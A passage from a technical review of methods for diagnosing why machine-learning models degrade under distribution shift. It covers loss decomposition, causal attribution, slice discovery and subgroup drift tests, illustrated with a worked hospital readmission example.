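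An autoencoder cannot detect a concept for which it has no feature, so a change may have happened even if it is missing from the list. Two autoencoders trained on the same data can also learn different features, and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that many of the features present in only one of them were meaningful. In several cases, LatentDiff's captioning part found the right concept when the autoencoder had no suitable feature.

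The long list also brings back the problem of multiple tests. Suppose 60,000 independent features each occur in 10% of texts, and nothing has changed. With 1,000 texts in each dataset, the largest difference would still be five or six percentage points. A language model that rereads the same texts can show that a feature has the wrong name, but the analyst needs held-out data to check whether the difference arose by chance.

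## Which part of the shift made the model worse

A model's owner usually cares more about how much worse the model got than about how much the data changed, and the two can differ widely. In the hospital, the mix of patient groups accounts for 95% of the KL divergence but much less of the added error. To measure its share of the added error, an analyst has to split the change in average *loss* among the parts of the shift. Loss is a number that measures how wrong each prediction is. For a yes-or-no prediction, it can be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, which makes the average loss the error rate.

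### Splitting the rise in error

Let p(x) and q(x) be the shares of source and target records with inputs x, and let R_p(x) and R_q(x) be the model's average loss on those records in each dataset. The change in average loss is then

$$\sum_x q(x)R_q(x) - \sum_x p(x)R_p(x) = \underbrace{\sum_x (q-p)\,R_p}_{\text{covariates alone}} + \underbrace{\sum_x p\,(R_q-R_p)}_{\text{outcome alone}} + \underbrace{\sum_x (q-p)(R_q-R_p)}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

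The covariate part is how much the loss would have changed if only P(X) had changed, and the outcome part is how much it would have changed if only P(Y|X) had changed. The interaction appears only when both change for the same kind of record. The table gives the parts, in percentage points of error, for the hospital's model, which predicts "no readmission" for everybody.

| Part | Group A | Group B | Total |
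|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of groups alone | −3 | +9 | +6 |
| Readmission rates alone | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Interaction | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Total | −3 | +14 | +11 |

The order of replacement matters because the two changes interact. Group B's share of the patients grew by 30 percentage points and its readmission rate grew by 10, so the interaction added 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. These 3 points count toward whichever change comes second in the calculation, so the mix got 6 points in one order and 9 in the other. Shapley values divide the interaction equally, which gave the earlier 7.5 points for the mix and 3.5 for the readmission rates. Depending on the method, covariate shift is responsible for 55% to 82% of the added error, not 95%.

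The right split depends on what the operator wants to know. If the hospital could restore the old mix of patients, the error would fall by 9 points, from 25% to 16%. If it could instead bring group B's readmission rate back to 30%, the error would fall by 5 points, to 20%. The sum of these gains, 14 points, counts the interaction twice because each gain includes it. A manager would underestimate the benefit of better care for group B if they took it to be the Shapley value of 3.5 points.

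The harm also depends on the model. Suppose the hospital uses a different model that predicts "readmission" for every B patient, so that a nurse can call them after discharge.

| Model | Error, source → target | Mix of groups (Shapley) | Readmission given group (Shapley) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts "no readmission" for everybody | 14% → 25% | +7.5 points | +3.5 points |
| Predicts "readmission" for group B only | 22% → 35% | +16.5 points | −3.5 points |

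The data and the KL divergence are the same in both rows, but the outcome shift helps the second model because more of the B patients it flags now return.

### Attributing the loss to mechanisms

A causal graph lets the analyst divide the increase in loss among more than two causes. *Why did the Model Fail?* replaces source mechanisms with their target versions in every combination, as Budhathoki and colleagues do, and recalculates the model's average loss each time.

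Most of these combinations never occurred. The hospital has no records from a period with the new mix of patients and the old readmission rates, so the method simulates one by weighting the source records. Each A patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each B patient a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. After weighting, readmitted A patients make up 5% of the records instead of 8%, and readmitted B patients make up 15% instead of 6%. The weighted error is 20%, so the change in mix alone raises the error by 6 points.

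Domain classifiers supply the weights when there are too many features to count cases. For a variable X_j with direct causes PA_j, the weight is a ratio of odds:

$$w_j = \frac{\text{odds}(\text{target}\mid X_j,\mathrm{PA}_j)}{\text{odds}(\text{target}\mid \mathrm{PA}_j)}.$$

If the two datasets are the same size, the odds that a readmitted B patient is from the target are 3.33, and the odds for B patients in general are 2.5. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.33, the factor by which group B's readmission rate rose (0.40/0.30). The weight for several mechanisms is the product of their separate weights, so the number of classifiers grows linearly with the number of mechanisms, even though the number of combinations grows exponentially.

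The researchers work out one case by hand. A model predicts φX, the mean of X moves from μ₁ to μ₂, and the true slope of Y on X moves from θ₁ to θ₂. With squared error as the loss, the Shapley value of the covariate shift is

$$\tfrac12(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)\bigl[(\theta_1-\phi)^2+(\theta_2-\phi)^2\bigr].$$

Suppose the model was perfect at first, with φ = θ₁ = 1, the variance of X is 1, its mean moves from 0 to 2, and the slope changes to 2. The average squared error rises by 5. The covariate shift alone would have added nothing, because the old model was right for every value of X. The outcome shift alone would have added 1. The remaining 4 come from the interaction between the two shifts. Shapley values split the interaction equally, which gives 2 for the covariate shift and 3 for the outcome shift. The covariate shift increased the error caused by the outcome shift from 1 to 5, but an operator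 could fairly object to blaming it, since it would have been harmless by itself.

In one of the paper's several experiments with a known answer, the researchers used a generator of artificial portraits with nine adjustable attributes, such as "bald" and "smiling", and a classifier that predicted gender from the picture. They randomly changed the mechanisms of one to six attributes and kept the runs in which the classifier's accuracy changed by at least one percentage point. The method then named as many mechanisms as they had changed. It was always right when one had changed, 72% right on average with two, and between 85% and 93% right with three to six. Picking at random would get 22% right with two changed mechanisms, but 67% with six. Some of the apparent mistakes may be correct, since the method should attribute none of the accuracy change to a mechanism that changed without affecting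 the classifier.

A second test with these portraits varied how often people wore lipstick and how often their mouths were open, both over the same range. Accuracy fell by up to 6%, and the method attributed most of the fall to lipstick. This makes sense because lipstick has a correlation of −0.84 with the label "male" in these pictures, while an open mouth has almost none.

In another experiment, handwritten digits were coloured so that colour predicted the label better than shape did. When the link between colour and label changed, an ordinary network lost accuracy, and the method attributed the loss to that change. A network trained to do well on every combination of colour and label lost little accuracy under the same change.

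The clinical test used a model that predicts death in intensive care. The researchers trained it on patients from four hospitals in the American Midwest, after removing many older patients to create an age shift, and applied it to 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of that rise, or about 30%, to age. After the researchers added older Midwestern patients to the training data and retrained the model, the rise was 37% smaller. This worked better than retraining on the Southern patients alone or on both regions' patients together.

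The result supports the attribution to age, but the researchers had created the shift themselves and knew that the missing patients were available. Other mechanisms, such as the distribution of vital signs given age and other personal details, also contributed, and nobody knows how much each one did. The method also requires the right causal graph and can attribute the loss in performance only to variables in that graph. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, it attributed most of the lost accuracy to P(X), where X was the whole image, so a hospital would still need something like Kulinski and Inouye's translated slides to learn that the staining had changed.

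### When source and target barely overlap

Weighting works badly when the source has few records of a kind that is common in the target. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted source patients carry about as much information as 640 unweighted ones. If only 2% of them had been in group B, each B patient would have a weight of 25, and the 1,000 patients would carry about as much information as 78 unweighted ones. If none had been in group B, weighting could not have made up for their absence.

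Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this by comparing the two conditional distributions only where both datasets have records. They define a *shared distribution* with density

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is large where source and target are both common and zero where either is absent. In the hospital it consists of 68% A and 32% B patients. The table shows the model's error for each mix of patients.

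| Mix of patients | Share in group B | Error at source readmission rates | Error at target readmission rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 20% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| Shared | 32% | 16.3% | 19.5% |
| Target | 50% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

Every way of splitting the 11 points follows a path through this table from 14% to 25%. Cai and colleagues' method, DISDE, first changes the source mix to the shared mix at the old rates (2.3 points), then changes the rates (3.2 points), and finally changes the shared mix to the target mix (5.5 points). The outcome shift always contributes 10 points multiplied by a share of B patients, which is 20% in the source, 50% in the target, 32% in the shared distribution, and 35% for Shapley values, which average the source and the target.

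If the target also included patients from a children's ward and the source had none, we could not fill in the cell for the target mix at source rates. The shared distribution gives those children no weight, so all the model's errors on them are counted in the last step. Calling that step a covariate shift is partly a convention, because without source data on children we cannot tell whether their readmission rate changed.

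To estimate the two shared errors, the analyst trains a domain classifier on the inputs. If the datasets are the same size, the analyst weights each source record by its predicted probability of being from the target, and each target record by its predicted probability of being from the source. The records that are hardest to classify therefore count most. The analyst needs outcomes for some target records but no causal graph. DISDE also works only for losses that can be averaged over records, which excludes the F-1 score.

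Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on models that predict employment from American census data, using three shifts with known causes. The table gives the loss of accuracy for each step, in percentage points. The standard errors were between 0.3 and 1.3 points.

| Training data and target | Source → shared | Outcome shift | Shared → target | Repair | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, applied to Maryland, with education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education | 61% → 70% |
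| Only people aged 25 or under, applied to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under, applied to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the training data | 69% → 80% |

DISDE identified the type of shift correctly each time. The Maryland result also shows that an apparent "outcome shift", or change in P(Y|X), can come from a change in an unrecorded variable, as it did with the severity of illness in the hospital. People in Maryland have more education on average, and education affects employment, so leaving it out made employment appear to depend differently on the remaining inputs. Recording education helped, and it cost less than collecting enough Maryland data for a new model would have.

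The choice between collecting data and reweighting is less clear from these numbers. Cai and colleagues say to collect new data when the last step is large and to reweight when the first step is large. In the third experiment, the last step was more than twice as large as the first, yet reweighting raised accuracy by 11 points. They concede that the boundary between the two covariate steps is somewhat arbitrary. Trying every repair on every problem would be a stronger test.

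DISDE can also use a model's internal features in place of the raw inputs. Cai and colleagues did this with two classifiers of land use in satellite images, both trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was a domain-adversarial network, which is trained to find features that look the same in old and new images.

| Step | Ordinary network | Domain-adversarial network |
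|---|---|---|
| Source → shared | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Outcome given the features | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Shared → target | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Total loss of accuracy, in points | 7.4 | 7.0 |

The special training removed most of the loss due to covariate shift, but the features no longer had the same relation to land use in both periods, and the total loss hardly changed. Both networks used the same images, so whether a loss counts as covariate or outcome shift depends on which features the analyst conditions on.

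### How often the outcome shift dominates

Outcome shifts seem to be common in tabular data about people. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a benchmark called WhyShift to test more than 86,000 model configurations on natural shifts in five tabular datasets. They found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common type, and they criticize earlier benchmarks for implicitly focusing on covariate shift.

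Testing many configurations makes the result less dependent on any one model, but they all use the same five datasets, which are too few to estimate how often outcome shifts dominate in deployed systems. Missing columns may also explain part of the pattern, as in the Maryland example. The balance may be different for images, since the person who labels a tissue slide works from the same image that the model receives. Liu and colleagues' finding is still a good reason not to assume that reweighting will repair a model that uses tabular data.

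### Finding the features behind an outcome shift

Once the analyst knows that P(Y|X) changed, the next step is to find which features are involved. One approach is to fit separate models to the source and target data and compare their predictions. But both models contain errors, and the difference between them can involve many features even if only one relationship changed. The target may also have too few records to fit its own model.

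*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* therefore keeps the source model and learns only a correction to it. For a yes-or-no outcome, its method, SGShift, assumes that

$$\log\text{-odds of } Y \text{ in the target} = h(X) + \phi(X)^\top\delta,$$

where h(X) is the log-odds predicted by the source model, φ(X) is a list of simple functions of the features, and δ is a list of coefficients. By default φ(X) is just the standardized features, but it can include products of pairs. SGShift chooses δ to minimize the average loss on the target plus λ∑|δ_k|. This penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the features with non-zero coefficients form the explanation.

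In the hospital, a source model that predicts a 10% risk for group A and 30% for group B needs no correction for group A, but its log-odds for group B must rise from −0.85 to −0.41. A single coefficient of about 0.44 on membership in group B describes the entire outcome shift, although the penalty would shrink the estimate somewhat.

Under the paper's assumptions, the squared error in δ is at most of the order of

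$$\frac{a \log K}{n},$$

where a is the number of coefficients that are truly non-zero, K is the number of functions and n is the number of target records. Doubling K from 100 to 200 raises this bound by only 15%, but halving the number of target records doubles it. The result is about the size of the coefficients and does not guarantee that the basic method lists the right features.

The correction can also pick up errors that the source model already had. If the model always underestimated the risk for old patients, the correction would include age even though nothing had changed. A variant, SGShift-A, learns two corrections at once, one for both datasets and one for the target only. It penalizes the shared correction less, so existing errors tend to go into that one. Another variant uses the knockoffs described earlier.

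In the reported experiments, SGShift found planted changes much more accurately than the comparison methods. On real data, it found that respiratory failure was less strongly associated with COVID-19 hospitalization after the Omicron variant appeared, which agrees with the medical literature. This agreement is encouraging, but it is easier to find support for a result after seeing it than to predict the result beforehand.

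The coefficients do not measure how much harm each feature did. The hospital's coefficient of 0.44 is the same whether group B makes up 1% or 50% of the patients. SGShift also considers only recorded features, so if education is missing, it may list whichever features best stand in for it. It assumes that the correction involves few features, which is plausible after a change to one policy but less so after a pandemic.

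### Sparse shifts without target outcomes

All the methods above need some outcomes from the target. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, estimate the loss without them. Their method, EPA, reweights the source records so that chosen averages match those of the target. Of all the weights that achieve this, it takes the ones with the smallest KL divergence from the original source, which keeps the weights as even as possible. Record i gets the weight

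$$\lambda_i = \frac{e^{\xi\cdot\Phi(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\xi\cdot\Phi(x_j)}},$$

where Φ lists the quantities to match and ξ is a list of numbers, one for each, that the method adjusts until the averages agree.

The choice of Φ matters because different distributions can have the same mean. Records at −1 and 1 have the same mean as records at −2 and 2 but no values in common. EPA therefore divides each feature, and the model's prediction, into ten bins and matches the share of records in every bin. This still misses changes in correlation unless they alter the predictions.

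EPA assumes that a shift comes from a small set of features, either alone or together with the outcome. It also assumes that the remaining features have the same distribution in source and target, given that set and the outcome. EPA tries different sets, reweights the source to match the target on each one, and estimates the remaining distance between the reweighted source and the target. It then picks the smallest set whose distance is within 5% of the lowest. In the earlier example with the faulty indoor thermometer, though, there may be no small set for which the reweighted source matches the target well, because the fault also changed how the two thermometers relate.

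Amoukou and colleagues report that EPA estimates the target error 30% to 70% better than leading alternatives, runs about ten times faster and identifies features more precisely. In the hospital, however, EPA would match the share of B patients and estimate an error of 20%, when the true error is 25%. The missing 5 points come from the outcome shift, including its interaction with the mix. The researchers acknowledge that no reweighting method can give a reliable estimate when no single model would work well on both datasets, which an operator can't check without outcomes.

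### Changes in average predictions

Companies sometimes care about a model's average prediction for its own sake. A bank whose model starts approving more loans will want to know why, even before any borrower has had time to default. ShapShift, the tree-based method of Bewley and colleagues, is designed to explain such changes in the average prediction.

A tree's average prediction is fully determined by the probabilities that a record goes one way or the other at each split, among the records that reach it. ShapShift replaces these probabilities with their values in the target data, in every combination, and calculates Shapley values. Suppose a tree approves 10% of unemployed applicants, 40% of employed applicants who earn under $50,000, and 80% of other employed applicants.

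| Probability | Source | Target | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant is employed | 60% | 70% | +5.5 points |
| Employed applicant earns under $50,000 | 50% | 25% | +6.5 points |
| Average approval rate | 40% | 52% | +12 points |

The contributors are conditional probabilities because an analyst can change one without changing the others. If they were the shares of the three subgroups, raising one would require lowering the other two, and the answer would depend on how the analyst split the reduction between them.

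In a test on California house prices, Bewley and colleagues used a tree with 12 leaves to compare low-income and high-income areas. The average predicted price was $60,400 higher in the high-income areas. Two differences accounted for more than half of this gap. A larger share of houses in the high-income areas had over six rooms, and a smaller share of those large houses had more than one bedroom, which perhaps indicates more rooms for leisure.

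Most deployed tree models combine many trees, so the splits of one tree don't determine the model's average prediction. ShapShift therefore adds one more contributor, the change in the combined model's average prediction within the leaves of the chosen tree. The Shapley value of this contributor is the part of the change that the tree's splits don't explain. ShapShift runs the calculation for every tree and reports the one with the smallest unexplained part. In a forest of 100 trees that predicted whether breast tumours were malignant, the predicted malignancy rate was 25 percentage points lower after January 1989 than during that month. The unexplained part ranged from 31% of the change for the worst tree to 0.4% for the best. Using the best tree, ShapShift attributed most of the fall to a single measurement of the cells' nucleoli. The calculation took about one second.

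For other models, such as neural networks, ShapShift grows a new tree. With either kind of tree, a small unexplained part does not prove that the explanation is good. If the average prediction rises in one leaf and falls in another, the two changes can cancel, and the tree would seem to explain everything. Two trees could also have equally small unexplained parts but attribute the change to different subgroups.

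A change in predictions is also different from a loss of accuracy. The bank's approvals may have risen because its applicants are better off. The hospital model predicts "no readmission" for everyone in both periods. Its error rose by 11 points, but its average prediction stayed the same, so ShapShift has nothing to explain.

### Comparing the model's explanations

Another approach that doesn't need target outcomes is to compare how features contribute to a model's predictions in the source and target data. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) does this with Shapley values, which show how far each feature moved an individual prediction above or below the average. For a linear model with independent features, the value for feature j is a_j(x_j − μ_j), where a_j is the feature's coefficient and μ_j its mean. The method trains a domain classifier on the Shapley values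 of source and target records. If the classifier does better than chance, there has been an *explanation shift*, and the classifier's coefficients show which features are involved.

The method ignores shifts in features the model doesn't use, because their Shapley values are always zero. It can also detect some changes that tests of single features miss. In one experiment, the outcome was the product of two features plus noise, and the correlation between the features rose from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 records from each distribution, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the features gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. Tests on their Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

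But an explanation shift can be harmless. In that experiment, the relation between features and outcome stayed the same. Mougan and colleagues give a clearer example, in which one feature lies between 0 and 1, the other lies between 1 and 2, and the outcome is their sum plus noise. If the features swap ranges, the Shapley values change, but a model that adds the two features predicts just as well as before.

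Explanation shift also has the reverse failure, which is worse, because it cannot detect a pure outcome shift. The Shapley values depend only on the model and the inputs, and any test on the inputs alone has the same limit. Mougan and colleagues accept that no method can reliably predict a model's decline without outcomes, and they present theirs as a source of hints.

The fraud study *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* provides a partial test on real data. The supervised classifier kept its performance, but an *Isolation Forest* got much worse under the same shift. This model is trained without fraud labels and gives a high score to transactions that a few random splits can separate from the rest. Between the first and last of the four later windows, the area under its precision–recall curve, which summarizes how well it ranks frauds above other transactions, fell by 46%. For a random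 ranking, this area equals the fraud rate, which fell by only 13%, so the lower fraud rate probably doesn't explain most of the decline.

The Isolation Forest's explanations changed much less than its performance. They came from ExIFFI, a method that gives credit to the features whose splits isolated a transaction. Feature rankings in neighbouring windows had correlations of 0.81 to 0.83, and the five most important features received 18% of the total credit in the first window and 17% in the last. An operator watching only these rankings would have had little reason to suspect that detection had become so much worse.

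The study did not run Mougan and colleagues' detector, so it does not prove that the detector would have missed the problem. With so many transactions in each window, a domain classifier might well have detected the small changes in the explanations, but it would not have shown that a large loss of performance accompanied them. The evidence comes from one dataset in a single-author preprint, and an unsupervised model may behave differently from the supervised models for which explanation shift was designed.

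The explanations also became slightly less accurate. The study replaced the five features that ExIFFI ranked highest with their typical training values and measured how much the model's score changed. The average change fell from 3.5% to 3.2%, a relative decline of 9%. In models retrained on newer data, the top features from the old model's explanations had only 72% to 77% of the effect of the new models' own top features. Retraining a model can therefore change its explanations, so an operator who wants to study a shift in the data should explain the old and new records with the same model.

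## Which subgroups the model fails

The hospital's error rose by 11 points on average. It did not change in group A, and it rose by 10 points in group B. An average can also hide a problem completely if the model gets much worse for a small group and slightly better for everybody else.

*Slice discovery* is the search for groups of records on which a model makes many errors. Researchers developed it to check a model on a single dataset, so using it to explain a shift requires asking separately where the error is high, where it has risen, and where the data changed. The answers differ between the hospital's two possible models.

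| Quantity, source → target | Group A | Group B | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 80% → 50% | 20% → 50% | |
| Error if the model predicts "no readmission" for everybody | 10% → 10% | 30% → 40% | 14% → 25% |
| Error if the model predicts "readmission" for group B only | 10% → 10% | 70% → 60% | 22% → 35% |

The data changed in both groups, and group B has the higher error with either model. But the error in group B rose only with the model that predicts "no readmission" for everybody. With the other model, group B's error fell by 10 points, and the overall error rose only because group B became larger. A slice discovery algorithm run on the target data would return group B for both models. An operator could then wrongly conclude that both models had become worse for group B.

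### Searching through rules

In a table, a slice can be defined by a rule such as "employed and aged 20 to 30". A table with 14 columns of five values each has 70 possible rules with one condition, 2,275 with two and 45,500 with three. Many of these rules cover only a few records, and the model's error will be high on some of those by chance.

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, introduced a search method called Slice Finder. It compares the losses in each slice S with those in the rest of the data, S′. A slice must pass Welch's t-test, which compares two averages and allows the groups to differ in size and variance. It must also have a large enough *effect size*,

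$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,(\text{average loss in } S - \text{average loss in } S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}},$$

where σ² is the variance of the losses. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The second condition excludes trivial differences in very large slices.

A model of income in the 1994 American census data illustrates this. Its average loss was 0.41 for men and 0.45 for people in professional occupations, but the effect size was larger for men (0.28) than for professionals (0.18). This is because women, the comparison group for men, had an average loss of only 0.22, while people outside professional occupations averaged about 0.33.

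Slice Finder tests rules with one condition first, then adds conditions one at a time. It doesn't extend a rule that has already passed both tests, so the rules it returns are short and cover many records. They can also be too broad. If the model fails only for patients over 70 in group B, group B as a whole may pass both tests, and the search would never reach the more precise rule.

Testing so many slices also produces false discoveries. Slice Finder limits them with *α-investing*, which starts with a budget for error, draws on it for each test and adds to it after each rejected null hypothesis. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this doesn't require knowing the number of tests in advance. Slice Finder uses all of its current budget on each test, which assumes that the real problems will come early because it tests the largest slices first.

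Chung and colleagues created known problems by choosing random slices and flipping each label in them with 50% probability. The search through rules found these slices more accurately than a decision tree, which cannot return overlapping slices. Both did better than k-means clustering, whose clusters had an average effect size of about zero, so grouping similar records may not find the ones a model gets wrong.

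Later methods made the search faster. *AutoSlicer* (2022) extends the rules with the lowest p-values first and discards any rule that covers too few records. It can also skip every longer version of a discarded rule, because adding a condition never makes a rule cover more records. *SliceLine* (2021) uses linear algebra to search the same kind of rules.

### Finding slices of images

Images have no columns from which to build rules that define subgroups. For example, models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have learned to rely on the presence of chest drains, which doctors insert as a treatment. These models often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, but the hospital's records may have no column for whether a patient had one.

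Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a method that looks for such slices in three steps. It first computes an embedding z for each image, using CLIP or a similar model. It then sorts the images into slices with a *mixture model*, which assumes that each image came from one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own distributions of embeddings, of true labels y and of predictions ŷ. The method chooses the groups to maximize

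$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

where S_j means membership of group j. If γ is zero, this is ordinary clustering by appearance. A larger γ favours groups with the same kind of error, such as images of empty sky that the model labels "bird".

In its last step, Domino finds a phrase to describe each slice. It averages the embeddings in the slice and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, which should leave what distinguishes the slice from other members of that class. It then searches a long list of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the difference.

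Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems with known slices, made from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The model did badly on a slice because the slice was rare in the training data, its labels were often wrong, or the model relied on a misleading correlation, as with the chest drains. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first for 35% to 41% of the slices, depending on why the model failed, and among the top ten for 49% to 57%.

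In tests of real trained models on photographs, CLIP and an image-only embedding did equally well. Both scored nearly 15 percentage points higher than the model's own internal features on *precision-at-10*, the share of a slice's ten top-ranked images that belong to the true slice. This measure ignores every image after the tenth, so a high score doesn't mean that the rest of the slice is right.

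On photographs with rare or mislabelled slices, the mixture model's precision-at-10 was 0.64, about twice that of the next-best method. But on slices caused by a misleading correlation, it did worse than sorting the images by their true and predicted labels. That makes sense for the chest X-rays, because sorting this way groups together the collapsed lungs that the classifier missed, and these will mostly be the ones without drains.

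PlaneSpot, a later method, compresses the model's own features to two dimensions and clusters them together with the model's confidence in its predictions. Domino's experiments did not include PlaneSpot, so they cannot show which method is better, though researchers have since compared the two in a user study. The Domino figures date from 2022, and Domino may well find more slices with newer embeddings.

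### From high error to increased error

An analyst can use slice discovery to explain a shift by running it on the target data, applying the same rules or clusters to the source data, and comparing the error in each slice between the two. In the hospital, this would show group B's error rising from 30% to 40% with one model and falling from 70% to 60% with the other.

As in localization, using the same target records to find the slices and to measure their error exaggerates the result. Suppose each of 100 slices has 80 records and a true error of 20% in both the source and the target. By chance, the worst slice in the target will have a measured error of about 31%, while its error in the source will average 20%. The analyst would report a rise of about 11 points even though the true error had not changed.

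An effect-size threshold that works for finding high error rates can also be too strict for finding increases in error. In the target data, group B's effect size compared with group A is 0.74, above the 0.4 that Chung and colleagues used in their experiments. The rise in group B's error rate from 30% to 40% has an effect size of only 0.21, although it means ten more wrong predictions per hundred B patients.

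Slices with no counterpart in the source, such as patients in a new children's ward, have no earlier error to compare with.

### Tracking subgroups chosen in advance

An operator can also choose the subgroups before deployment and track each one, instead of searching the target data for slices. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2025) presents DriftInspector, a method that does this. During training, it lists every combination of feature values that covers at least a set share of the records, such as 1%. After deployment, it compares the model's accuracy on each subgroup in a recent window of data with its accuracy in an earlier reference window.

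If the model is right about k of a subgroup's n records, DriftInspector estimates the accuracy as μ = (k + 1)/(n + 2), with variance ν = μ(1 − μ)/(n + 3). The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{|\mu_{\text{reference}}-\mu_{\text{current}}|}{\sqrt{\nu_{\text{reference}}+\nu_{\text{current}}}}.$$

It raises an alarm if t exceeds 5 for any subgroup. The formula does not depend on the sign of the change, so an improvement can also trigger an alarm.

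The threshold of 5 for t is strict because so many subgroups are tested. The census data have 192,099 combinations that cover at least 1% of the records, and a Bonferroni correction for that many tests would require a t of about 5.15. With such a strict threshold, small changes go undetected. With 1,000 hospital patients in each period, the t for group B is only about 2.5, and the hospital would need about four times as many patients to reach the threshold. In the census experiment, a window held about 4,000 records. By the formula, accuracy in a subgroup with 1% of those records would have to fall from 85% to about 37% to trigger an alarm.

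Giobergia and colleagues changed the data in one randomly chosen subgroup at a time and counted how often each detector flagged the change. They flipped labels in the census data and blurred images in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. This tests local monitoring more directly than the earlier experiment with a detector for each cluster. The other detectors in the table monitor only the overall error.

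| Detector | Census: false alarms | Census: missed shifts | Portraits: false alarms | Portraits: missed shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0% | 45% | 0% | 24% |
| DDM | 2% | 25% | 7% | 12% |
| Page–Hinkley | 2% | 26% | 57% | 2% |
| DriftInspector | 2% | 15% | 0% | 2% |

DriftInspector's advantage came from detecting shifts in small subgroups. When the affected subgroup made up 10% or more of the data, most of the methods detected nearly every shift. The test favoured DriftInspector because each affected subgroup was one of the combinations it could monitor. A real shift may affect a region that no short rule describes, or people who were too rare in the training data to form a subgroup.

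The ranking of subgroups is useful but repetitive. In one example, the researchers blurred portraits of young people with big lips, wavy hair and lipstick, which lowered the model's accuracy on this subgroup by 62 percentage points. The subgroup ranked 17th, and many of those above it were narrower versions of it, with added conditions such as "oval face". It rose to second after the researchers removed longer rules that hardly changed t.

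Such a list revealed a failure in a spam filter that Giobergia and colleagues trained on the oldest third of 33,716 real emails, about half of them spam, and applied to the rest. The overall share of legitimate emails marked as spam did not rise, but among emails containing the words "date" or "schedule" it went from almost zero to more than 80%. When the researchers read these emails, they found automated internal messages that the company had started sending after the training period. An operator could fix this without retraining the whole filter, for example by exempting the sender. This dataset has no record of its true shifts, so nobody knows how many others the method missed.

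### Testing for a large fall and its cause

DriftInspector can find a subgroup for which a model has become less accurate, but it cannot determine whether a covariate shift or an outcome shift is responsible. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, which tests for both. The user chooses a minimum subgroup size ε, such as 5% of the records, and a tolerance τ, the largest acceptable rise in error.

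With R_p and R_q again standing for the model's average source and target loss at given inputs, the rise in loss within a subgroup A is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R_q\mid A]-\mathbb{E}_p[R_p\mid A] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R_q-R_p\mid A]}_{\text{outcome shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R_p\mid A]-\mathbb{E}_p[R_p\mid A]}_{\text{covariate shift}}.$$

The first stage of SHIFT tests two null hypotheses, one for the outcome part and one for the covariate part. Under each, that part is at most τ in every subgroup larger than ε. The table shows both parts, in percentage points, for the hospital's model that predicts "no readmission" for everybody.

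| Subgroup | Outcome shift | Covariate shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All patients | 5 | 6 | 11 |

The outcome shift occurs entirely in group B. Half of the target patients are in that group, so its 10-point shift adds 5 points to the population average, which is the full amount in the bottom row. The covariate part is zero within each group because the patient's group is the only input, so all patients in a group have the same input. With a tolerance of 5 points, both null hypotheses are false, one because of group B and the other because of the population as a whole.

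SHIFT cannot test every subgroup, so it uses half of the data to find a promising one. For the outcome test, it trains models to estimate R_p and R_q and selects the records where R_q − R_p is greater than τ. In the hospital, these are the B patients. It then uses the other half to test whether R_q − R_p is greater than τ on average in the selected subgroup. The covariate test needs a more complicated search for the best subgroup, but the rest of the procedure is similar.

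Errors in the trained models can bias the result, so SHIFT adds a correction for them. In a simulation with no outcome shift, the uncorrected test falsely detected one, while the corrected test had a false alarm rate close to the intended 5%.

The covariate test can give misleading results for another reason. Suppose a model misclassifies 40% of smokers and no one else. Half of the patients smoke, and the share who live in a city falls from 80% to 20% among both smokers and non-smokers. The overall error stays at 20%, but the error in the subgroup "smokes or lives in a city" rises from 22% to 33% because it now includes fewer non-smokers. SHIFT avoids this by first removing features uncorrelated with the model's loss, such as city residence in this example.

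### Which variables explain the fall

If the first stage finds a large fall in performance, the second stage searches for a few variables, X_s, that explain it. For an outcome shift, SHIFT tests whether the target outcomes depend only on X_s and on the risk that a patient with the same inputs had in the source. For a covariate shift, it gives X_s their target distribution and keeps the source distribution of the other variables given X_s. In both cases, the null hypothesis is that this simpler shift leaves no more than τ of the fall unexplained in any subgroup. SHIFT flags the variables if it does *not* reject this hypothesis.

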